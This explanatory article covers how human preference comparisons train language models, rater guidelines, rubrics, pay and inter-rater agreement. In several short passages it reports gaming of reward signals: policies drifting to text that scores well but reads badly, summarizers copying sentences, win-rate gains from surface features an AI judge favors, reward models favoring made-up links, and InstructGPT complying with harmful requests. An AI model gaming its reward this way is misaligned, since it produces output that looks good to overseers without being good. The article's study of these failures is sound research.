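# Human preference data for RLHF: how raters compare model completions and what is known about training on usage logs

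## How human comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. A person reads a prompt and two or more of the model's responses to it, called completions, and picks the best one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second model to predict which completion people will prefer, and its predictions become the reward for training the first. In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF to train GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, to follow instructions, and named the resulting model InstructGPT.

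Raters are people paid to compare completions. Companies also call them labelers, annotators or AI trainers. A comparison is a single judgment that one completion is better than another, and a preference label is the record of its outcome.

### Four stages and the human input to each

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. People wrote that text for their own purposes, and no one judges the model's output at this stage. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

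The next step is supervised fine-tuning. Raters write demonstrations, which are the answers they would want to see, and the model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step. One weakness of imitation, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), is that the training objective does not distinguish between a serious error, such as a made-up fact, and a trivial one, such as the wrong choice among synonyms.

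The third stage uses comparisons to train a reward model. Engineers take a fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, with one that gives a single number. They then train the model until that number tends to be higher for the completions that raters chose. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for this stage, and their raters ranked four to nine completions at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

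Reinforcement learning, the last stage, needs prompts alone: 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, without any human labels. The language model, which at this point goes by the name of policy, writes a completion. The reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in this case) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring completions become more likely. Left to itself this process can drift into text that scores well and reads badly, so engineers subtract a penalty from the score:

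R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the completion and r is the reward model's score. π and π₀ are the probabilities of that completion under the current policy and under the policy before this stage began, and β sets the size of the penalty. A completion that training has made ten times as likely has its reward reduced by 2.3β. The penalty keeps the policy from producing only one kind of answer and keeps completions close to those the reward model was trained on.

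Raters preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT's output 85% of the time.

The method was used on simulated robots and Atari games before it was applied to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of these tasks and asked which clip was better. On the robot tasks, training on 700 such choices nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true score, and 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no scoring formula was available. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. With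 5,000 comparisons they could steer the style of its text. Training on 60,000 comparisons of summaries produced what they called "smart copiers", models that copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained larger models to summarize, worked much more closely with their raters, and released 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation.

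### The Bradley-Terry model

A rater supplies a choice and the reward model has to supply a number. The bridge between the two is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a score and makes the chance that one item beats another depend only on the difference between their scores. For two completions A and B of the same prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

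The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the gap is 1.0 and the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2.0 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the gap. Christiano and colleagues compared the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates who will win.

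Training minimizes a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. For one comparison it is:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the gap of 1.0 above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A, as predicted, and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss over all comparisons, and an unexpected choice shifts them more than an expected one. If raters facing the same pair split 73 to 27, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.0. Disagreement among raters therefore produces a small gap in the reward model's scores, whether it comes from a close call, a difference in taste or carelessness.

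The formula also rests on assumptions about preferences that do not always hold. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, a single score per completion implies that A beats C 88% of the time. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert objects that preferences can be circular when the choice is complex, that they shift with framing, and that they have many dimensions, which the reward model reduces to one. Under the formula, errors also become vanishingly rare when the gap between scores is wide, whereas Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice.

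Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the language model directly on the same kind of human comparisons. It keeps the reward model's loss but scores a completion by β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], which measures how much more likely training has made that completion.

### Why comparisons and not scores

In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people had trouble making consistent fine distinctions when they had to give an absolute number, while tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Christiano and colleagues had the same experience with video clips. When they trained models on each kind of label, the model that learned from comparisons did much better on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games. They computed the labels for that test from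 the true score, so it is evidence about how well a model learns from comparisons but not about how consistently people make them.

A second reason has more to do with cost and skill. Lambert argues in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. For example, a rater who could never write a decent sonnet may still pick the better of two.

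The drawback of comparisons is that a preference label is only relative. The chosen completion may still be wrong, and sometimes both are. In many collection schemes, raters also report how strong their preference is or rate each completion, but developers commonly reduce all this to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

### Labels on the model's own completions

A reward model is reliable only on text similar to the completions it learned from. As the policy changes, it starts to write kinds of text that no rater has judged. The reward model's scores for that text are unreliable, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever happens to score high. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the resulting failure, overoptimization, to this shift in the text. The usual remedy is to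 collect labels on completions from the current model, which are called "on-policy". Completions from another source are "off-policy". Lambert notes that people use "on-policy" loosely for preference data, to cover any completions from the current family of models.

Early experiments showed that collecting new labels throughout training can improve the result. When Christiano and colleagues gathered labels only at the start, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. When Ziegler and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, raters preferred the policy trained with continuously refreshed labels to the one trained without them 71% of the time. On the simpler style tasks, refreshing the labels made no difference.

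Recent work mostly suggests that preference training works better when the completions come from the model being trained. *CroCo* (2026) reports that preference tuning EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on completions from a smaller, weaker model, aya-3B, added at most 1.7 points and often nothing, while tuning it on its own completions improved it in 10 of 14 settings. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that outside completions did worse even when they came from a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reward model trained on them led to a 22.4% win rate, against 26.8% with the policy's own completions. Mixing the two raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the score on a medical benchmark flat, which suggests that the extra wins came from surface features the AI judge favored. The reward model's base model seems to matter as well. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran PPO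 with 17 reward models and found that results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy were built on different base models.

A model does not always gain more from comparisons of its own completions, however. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, tuned several models with DPO. Llama-3 gained 9.5 points on a chat benchmark from its own completions and 3.1 from an existing dataset. Zephyr, which started much lower, gained 5.6 from its own completions and 12.7 from the dataset. After that first round, Zephyr's own completions helped it four times as much as the dataset did. The researchers think a weak model first needs variety it cannot produce itself, and benefits from judgments of its own writing only later. A model supplied the labels in this study, as in *Chasing the Tail*, so the size of these effects with human raters is less certain.

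The comparisons a company pays for go out of date, because a dataset collected on last year's model records choices between texts that this year's model may no longer produce.

### Human comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses RLHF alongside two others, verifiable rewards and rubric rewards. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the completion, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. With rubric rewards, the completion earns points for meeting written criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the rubric reward as a weighted sum. If three criteria have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a completion that meets only the first two earns 0.8.

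In rubric scoring, a language model usually decides whether each criterion is met. This makes it a form of AI feedback, which means labels or scores produced by a model instead of a person. In an older form of AI feedback, the model simply chooses between two completions. Shan and Shao credit Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, with pioneering the use of written principles to guide such judgments.

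Developers still use human preferences mainly for questions with no single right answer, such as which poem is better or which explanation is clearer. Even for these questions, the role of human preferences varies between developers.

- The developers of Step 3.5 Flash kept something close to the classic design for such tasks. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a reasoning model compares each completion with a fixed reference, and it learned to do so from curated preference pairs, with a loss like the one above.
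- *GLM-5* (2026) describes a blend of fixed rules and two kinds of reward model. Its developers also brought in answers by human experts as anchors of style, because training on model output alone tended towards verbose and formulaic prose.
- DeepSeek went furthest. For tasks that are hard to check, its engineers dropped the conventional reward model, used rubrics, and had the policy itself act as judge, with what *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

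The company does not specify how small "minimal" is, and companies typically do not publish their mix of human and AI preference data. Lambert writes that the balance in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with its full human preference data and the methods behind it. Human comparisons clearly still matter to some developers, but nobody outside the companies can say what percentage of the data they make up.

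### The three parts of a preference record

Whatever the mix, a preference record has three parts: a prompt, the completions and a label. Each can come from somewhere different.

| Study | Prompts | Completions | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Posts by Reddit users | Several models, plus the posters' own summaries | Paid raters |
| Ouyang and colleagues | API customers and raters | OpenAI's models | Paid raters |
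| Sun and colleagues, on-policy runs | A public dataset | The model in training | Another model |
| *Chasing the Tail*, off-policy run | An existing training set | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |

The "human" in RLHF strictly refers to the source of the labels, while "user data" may refer only to the prompts. When a customer's request was used in InstructGPT's comparisons, a contractor, not the customer, chose between the completions by guessing what the customer had wanted.

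## What a rater is asked to do

Raters choose between completions by following instructions that the AI company wrote. The instructions define "better", and two definitions can produce opposite labels for the same pair. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how its raters worked on InstructGPT, including screenshots of what they saw.

### The InstructGPT raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. Customers' prompts could touch on anything, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who would notice toxic, sexual, violent or politically charged text. They gave candidates a screening test:

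- Candidates flagged sensitive passages in a set of prompts and completions, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- They ranked several completions of the same prompt, and the researchers again checked for agreement.
- They wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and it hoped this question would still give the team a broad range.

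The researchers looked for about 75% agreement and an average grade of 6, but these were soft cutoffs and the final selection was subjective. A test like this removes careless candidates, but also careful ones whose rankings differ from the researchers' for good reasons.

New raters went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI kept the team small partly to allow this close contact. The instructions changed during the project as the researchers fixed confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure.

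For each task, the rater first had to work out what the customer wanted. If the request was too unclear, or needed expertise the rater lacked, the rater was supposed to skip it. Otherwise the rater read the completions one at a time and scored each for overall quality, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). The rater then answered yes-or-no questions about the completion, including whether it followed the instruction, made anything up, contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. Ouyang and colleagues list eleven of these questions. For a while they also asked whether a completion was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text.

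Finally, the rater saw all the completions together and ranked them from best to worst. The published screenshot shows five summaries of a news article about parrots. The interface encouraged raters to give completions of similar quality the same rank. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor rank each set.

The researchers trained the reward model on the rankings. They used the scores and flags to see how training had changed the completions. For example, on tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, raters found made-up facts in 21% of InstructGPT's completions and 41% of GPT-3's.

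### Helpful first, or truthful and harmless first

Raters were to judge whether completions were helpful, truthful and harmless, and the instructions explained each word with examples. A helpful completion answers the question the user meant to ask, even if it is badly worded, and does not assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful summary adds no details that are not in the article. A harmless completion gives no bad real-world advice. In borderline cases, raters were to choose the completion they would rather get from a customer assistant.

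These aims can conflict. OpenAI had raters put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models because, as Ouyang and colleagues wrote, "this is what we really care about".

The researchers trained InstructGPT by one standard and graded it by another because a model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, and they were not ready to decide which ones. Different products can tolerate different risks, so customers might need to set the limits themselves. The model might also have learned to refuse innocent requests. The team left these problems for later. As a result, InstructGPT usually did what users told it, even when that could cause harm. When instructed to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

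Even in the evaluations, raters were to favor a completion that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it was meant for a high-stakes purpose such as a loan application or medical advice.

### From rankings to comparisons

A reward model learns from pairs, so engineers have to break each ranking up. Each of K completions forms a pair with K − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is:

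K(K − 1) / 2

Four completions give 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs, and nine give 9 × 8 / 2 = 36. If a rater ranks four completions in the order A, B, C, D, the comparisons are A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. If B and C tie, only the other five comparisons remain.

Ranking nine completions produces 36 pairwise labels from one reading, but they are not 36 separate judgments. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, then A above C follows. An efficient sorting method can order nine items with at most 19 comparisons, so at least 17 of the 36 labels follow from the others. A ranking also cannot record circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

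Ouyang and colleagues at first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset. Each completion in a set of nine belongs to eight pairs, so the reward model could be trained on the same text eight times in a single pass through the data. As a result, it overfitted, learning the peculiarities of those texts and becoming worse at predicting choices outside the training data.

The solution was to train on all the pairs from a prompt together. The reward model scores each of the nine completions once, engineers compute the loss for all 36 pairs from those nine scores, and the model adjusts to their average:

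loss for one prompt = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

The sum runs over all the pairs, and dividing by their number gives a prompt with nine completions the same weight as a prompt with four. The reward model no longer overfitted, and it predicted new comparisons much more accurately. Training also took less compute, since the model processed each completion once instead of once for every pair. Each training step covered 64 prompts, or up to 2,304 comparisons.

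### Choices in a live conversation

Anthropic's raters compared responses to prompts they had written themselves, whereas InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to other people's prompts. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), workers chatted with a model about any task they liked. After each message, the worker saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that response. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

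The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant, but gave them some examples. In one, a user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. A response that quotes $317 for October 8 is "terrible", because the model can't look up prices and the user hasn't said when they want to fly. A good response acknowledges this, gives a rough price and suggests a search engine.

Anthropic selected workers by looking at their writing rather than at how well their choices matched the researchers'. It expected people who write well and start interesting conversations to judge well too. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the early data.

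Workers who write their own requests don't have to guess what the requests meant, and later turns show how the model handles follow-up questions. But the labels are hard to check. Researchers often check raters by giving everyone some items that the researchers have already labeled, or by giving the same item to several people. Bai and colleagues found that these methods did not fit open-ended conversations. Workers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because their choices were harder.

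The researchers collected data on harmful behavior separately. Workers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful (red-teaming) and picked the *more* harmful response at each turn. This let the researchers explore how badly the model could behave, but it also made the conversations increasingly harmful. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advise others to have workers pick the better response, even when the workers are trying to provoke a bad one.

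### Strength of preference

Raters are sometimes asked how much better the chosen completion is, because the choice alone doesn't show this. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had raters write a prompt, choose between two completions from different versions of the model, and mark the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta used pairs instead of long rankings mainly to get a wider variety of prompts, and collected over 1.4 million comparisons.

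Meta used the strength of preference as a margin, m, in the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

If the chosen completion scores 1.0 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. With that margin, the difference in scores has to grow to 2.0 to bring the loss back down to 0.31. Strong preferences get a larger margin, so the reward model learns to score those completions further apart.

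The reward model also agreed with raters more often when they reported a stronger preference. On Meta's helpfulness data, the helpfulness model picked the same completion as the rater 80.7% of the time when the rater had chosen "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time, close to chance, when the rater had chosen "negligibly better/unsure".

Developers use preference strength in different ways. Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. Meta dropped the margin for its next models because it helped less as the dataset grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta instead trained only on pairs that raters had marked "significantly better" or "better".

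*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) compared several training losses on the same data. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the ordinary loss and the loss with a margin both scored 91.5. Multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference, so that one "much better" rating counts as much as three "slightly better" ratings, raised the score to 92.7. Strength therefore seems worth recording, although the benefit depends on how engineers use it.

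### Edits and written reasons

For Llama 3, Meta also asked raters to improve some of the completions they had chosen. They could rewrite the text themselves or tell the model what to fix. The edited completion then ranks above the chosen one, which ranks above the rejected one, giving three pairs instead of one. Editing also helps when the better of two completions is still not very good, but it takes more time and skill than choosing.

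When the model used tools, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, raters judged each step separately. They chose between two possible messages, or edited one if both had major problems, and the task continued from the chosen or edited message. A rater could therefore approve a good search query and still reject the model's reasoning about what it found. For training examples based on very long documents, Meta relied mostly on generated data, because reading that much text was too tedious and slow for people.

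Wang and colleagues asked more people for more information about each pair. Three to five raters scored both completions on five-point scales for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They then picked one of seven options: three strengths of preference in each direction, or "Neither response is valid". They also wrote down their reasons.

The researchers gave raters no option for a tie, so that they would look for small differences instead of staying neutral. This seems to have worked to some extent. When two completions had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But in 22% of the samples, the raters' preferences averaged out to about zero, and the researchers left these ties out of training.

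They also filtered out disagreement. For each pair, they kept the three ratings closest to each other, and discarded the pair if even those were more than two points apart. For example, if four raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be discarded. After all the filtering, 7,118 pairs remained. These are less noisy than a single rater's choices, but each pair took several people's time, and the filter is most likely to remove pairs on which people really differ.

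Learning from the written reasons did not raise a model's score on RewardBench. A model that learned to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1, while one that learned only to name the better completion scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that models work out why one completion is better more effectively on their own than by copying people's explanations. They caution that the dataset was small and the explanations free-form. The reasons also let people see why a rater chose as they did. Nvidia kept the seven options in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which extended the collection to science, code and languages other than English.

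### How guidelines reverse a label

Suppose a user writes that a bakery's sales rose in 2023 and 2024 but fell in 2025, and asks for a sentence in a loan application that says sales have grown every year. Completion A is a polished sentence that says this. Completion B describes two years of growth and a recent dip, and warns that a false statement could get the applicant into trouble.

Under the instructions for InstructGPT's training data, a rater would probably choose A, because helpfulness to the user comes first and A does what the user asked. Mercor, a company that recruits raters, has a sample document called *Example RLHF guidelines* whose criteria also favor A. It tells raters to rank by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order", and to explain any trade-offs.

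Under the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations, the rater should choose B. Truthfulness comes first, and the exception for very helpful completions does not apply because loan applications are among the high-stakes cases listed in the instructions. Both raters have done their jobs properly, but their labels train the reward model to rank A and B in opposite orders.

Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so a score well below that means the two sets of labels often favor opposite kinds of response. Training on a mixture of both largely solved the problem.

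Meta used separate guidelines and reward models for helpfulness and safety. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could win a helpfulness comparison but would break the safety rules. Meta also excluded from its safety data every comparison in which the rater preferred an unsafe completion to a safe one. The researchers said they believed people would prefer safer responses, although the raters in those comparisons had not.

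Missing context can have the same effect as a different guideline. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give the example of a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class may want facts about nutrition and history, while someone else may care more about the effect on the food industry, so a different essay would be best for each. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 examples in which adding a different context reverses the preference.

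They also prove that a reward model's error is at most the error in guessing the context plus the error in judging the completions once the context is known. They suggest that when a prompt is ambiguous, paying people to spell out the context may be better than paying them to rank more completions. InstructGPT's raters usually had to guess the context because they could not see where the customer would use the text.

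### From choosing to writing rubrics

By 2026, much of the work had moved from general raters to professionals, and from choosing between completions to describing what makes one good. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists among the people who train models through platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains the change. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still not reliable enough. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars having professionals write tests.

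The article follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her work in content marketing to AI. She joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people did the following:

1. They made up a question that a user might ask a chatbot.
2. They wrote an ideal answer to it.
3. They listed, in detail, the criteria that made the answer ideal.

Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. The list of criteria becomes the rubric for scoring new completions. Nobody told Katya which company's model she was training.

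### What the work pays

The best current pay figures come from AITraining.jobs, a job board that tracks advertised pay. Its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, based on 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms. Most fall between $35 and $150. For programmers, *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $60. *The AI Training Rate Card* gives figures for other fields, covering jobs open to US residents.

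| Type of work | Advertised pay per hour |
|---|---|
| All AI training work | $50 (median) |
| Coding | $60 (median) |
| Mathematics and science, US | $90 (median) |
| Red-teaming and safety, US | $90 (median) |
| Law, medicine and finance, US | $24 to $300 (lowest and highest platform medians) |

The median can depend more on the platform than on the profession. In law, medicine and finance, it is 12.5 times as high at Surge AI as at Volga Partners. The overall figure also includes work other than rating or rubric writing, such as transcription and recording data for robots.

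Advertised rates also don't show how much work people get. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 per person a day, or less than three hours' work at $50 an hour. Projects can also end without notice. Katya's was put on hold two days after she started, and then canceled.

### What rubrics solve and what they leave to judgment

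An expert writes a rubric for a prompt rather than for a particular pair of completions, so it still works on completions from later models. A rubric can also show that both completions are bad, which a simple choice between them cannot. It records the expert's reasons, so others can check and dispute them.

A rubric makes the choice between conflicting guidelines visible, but the expert who writes it still has to make that choice by setting the weights. In the bakery example, a rubric might award 0.5 for saying what the user asked for, 0.3 for containing no false statements and 0.2 for suiting a loan application. Completion A, the false sentence, meets the first and last criteria and scores 0.7. Completion B, the honest one, meets the last two and scores 0.5. If the expert swaps the first two weights, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.7.

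A grader, usually a language model, also has to decide whether a completion meets each criterion. This is easy for "under 100 words" but hard for "suits a loan application", which requires much the same kind of judgment that a rater used to make. Merits and faults that the expert did not think to list do not affect the score.

Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize". A copywriter may know at once which of two slogans is better without being able to say why. Criteria can guide such judgments but not replace them. On her next project for Mercor, Katya assessed chatbots' conversations with what seemed to be real users, many of them apparently practicing their English. Her list of criteria included whether the tone was appropriate.

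## What agreement between raters does and does not show

Two raters who follow the same instructions often choose different completions. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two raters make the same choice, and researchers often publish it as a sign of label quality. It measures reliability (whether different raters, or the same rater on different days, give the same answer) but not validity (whether the answer reflects a real preference about the quality of the completions). For example, two raters who always picked the completion on the left would agree every time, but their labels would give no information about quality.

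### Correcting for chance

Raters who flipped coins would still agree on half of all pairs. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each kept the same overall mix of answers but gave them at random. If both choose A half the time, they will both pick A on 25% of pairs and both pick B on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. An agreement rate of 73% then gives:

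κ = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

*Demo* (2025), a study of AI evaluators, gives a kappa of at least 0.60 as a common standard for strong agreement, though many texts use 0.80. If raters choose each of the two options equally often, they would have to agree on 80% of pairs to reach 0.60 and 90% to reach 0.80.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if one answer dominates. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts checking a set of annotations agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was 0.067. They marked almost everything "correct", so experts answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 92% of the time. Preference data largely avoids this problem if the interface shuffles the completions, because neither position should then win much more than half the time.

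### Published agreement rates

Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement among the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data and, separately, among raters from the same vendors who produced no training data and did not take the screening test. For comparison, they quoted the rate at which the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project had agreed with each other.

Bai and colleagues compared workers' choices with those of Anthropic researchers on about 320 pairs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) later recruited 50 people online to judge pairs from the dataset Bai and colleagues had released, and checked their choices against the original labels.

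Recent agreement figures cover a wide range of tasks. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) quotes an agreement rate for MT-Bench, a 2023 chatbot test. For *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, three raters compared responses in the same conversations. For *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters labeled each of 400 comparisons of dementia-care dialogue. In the table, "about" marks a kappa calculated from the agreement rate, assuming raters chose each option equally often.

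| Study | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training raters with each other | 72.6% (± 1.5) | about 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% (± 1.3) | about 0.55 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% (± 4) | about 0.46 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with workers | about 63% | about 0.26 |
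| Wu | New raters with existing labels | 56.1% | about 0.12 |
| MT-Bench | Raters with each other | 81% | about 0.62 |
| *AttuneBench* | Three raters with each other | 57.6% (mean) | −0.02 to 0.23 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Three raters with each other | not comparable | 0.52 |

Even the researchers who designed the summarization task agreed on only about three pairs in four, so an agreement rate in the seventies doesn't mean that the contractors were careless. InstructGPT's unscreened raters agreed with each other more than the screened ones did, which is odd because the screening test had favored people who agreed with the researchers. The unscreened raters may have seen easier pairs or relied more on the same quick cues, such as length, either of which would raise agreement without improving their judgment.

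Bai and colleagues called their agreement figure poor. They had not selected workers for agreement, and they suspected the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

How ties are counted can matter more than any of this. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could rate two ideas as equal. Two people gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons, but they chose opposite sides on only 10%. The same labels yield an agreement rate of 44% or 90%, depending on whether it counts as a disagreement when one person picks a side and the other calls a tie. Published rates are hard to compare unless the raters had the same options.

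### What a 73% agreement rate can hide

Suppose that every pair has a better completion and that each rater finds it 84% of the time, with errors that have nothing to do with the other rater's. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.84² + 0.16² = 0.706 + 0.026 ≈ 0.73

Now suppose that 46% of pairs are so obvious that everyone agrees, and that raters flip a coin on the other 54%:

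0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73

The two datasets have the same agreement rate, but their labels differ in how much they reveal about which completion is better. When raters are right 84% of the time, every label carries some information, and a majority vote of five raters finds the better completion 97% of the time. When raters choose at random on 54% of pairs, the labels on those pairs carry no information, and a majority vote still picks a random winner.

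Collecting at least four labels per pair would show which description fits better. Three raters can only be unanimous or split 2–1, so an agreement rate of 73% means that they are unanimous about 60% of the time in both datasets. With five raters, the datasets would differ in how often the vote is 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2.

| Vote among five raters | Each rater right 84% of the time | 46% obvious, 54% coin flips |
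|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 42% of pairs | 49% of pairs |
| 4–1 | 40% | 17% |
| 3–2 | 18% | 34% |

Only one rater labeled most InstructGPT comparisons, so nobody can measure agreement on most of the training data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that having several raters label the same example could help show where raters disagree, and therefore where one model is unlikely to suit them all.

The same uncertainty makes a reward model's accuracy hard to interpret. In one experiment, InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the raters who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time. If raters choose at random on 54% of pairs, even a perfect reward model can only guess on those pairs and would score 73%, so these models were within one percentage point of the maximum. If each rater is instead right 84% of the time, a perfect model would score 84%, and these models fell almost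 12 points short.

Raters who disagree because they have different but settled tastes will repeat their own choices when asked again, while those who are guessing will often change them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they did not have to guess what someone else had wanted. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

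When raters repeated 75 comparisons, they preferred the same answer in 51 of them, or 68%. If they had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, and with so few comparisons the margin of error is about ten points. Still, they changed their judgments roughly as often as InstructGPT's raters disagreed with each other. The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the "much better" pairs.

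### Agreement on the wrong thing

High agreement can come from a shared mistake. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. If every worker makes this mistake, agreement rises and the reward model learns to favor made-up links.

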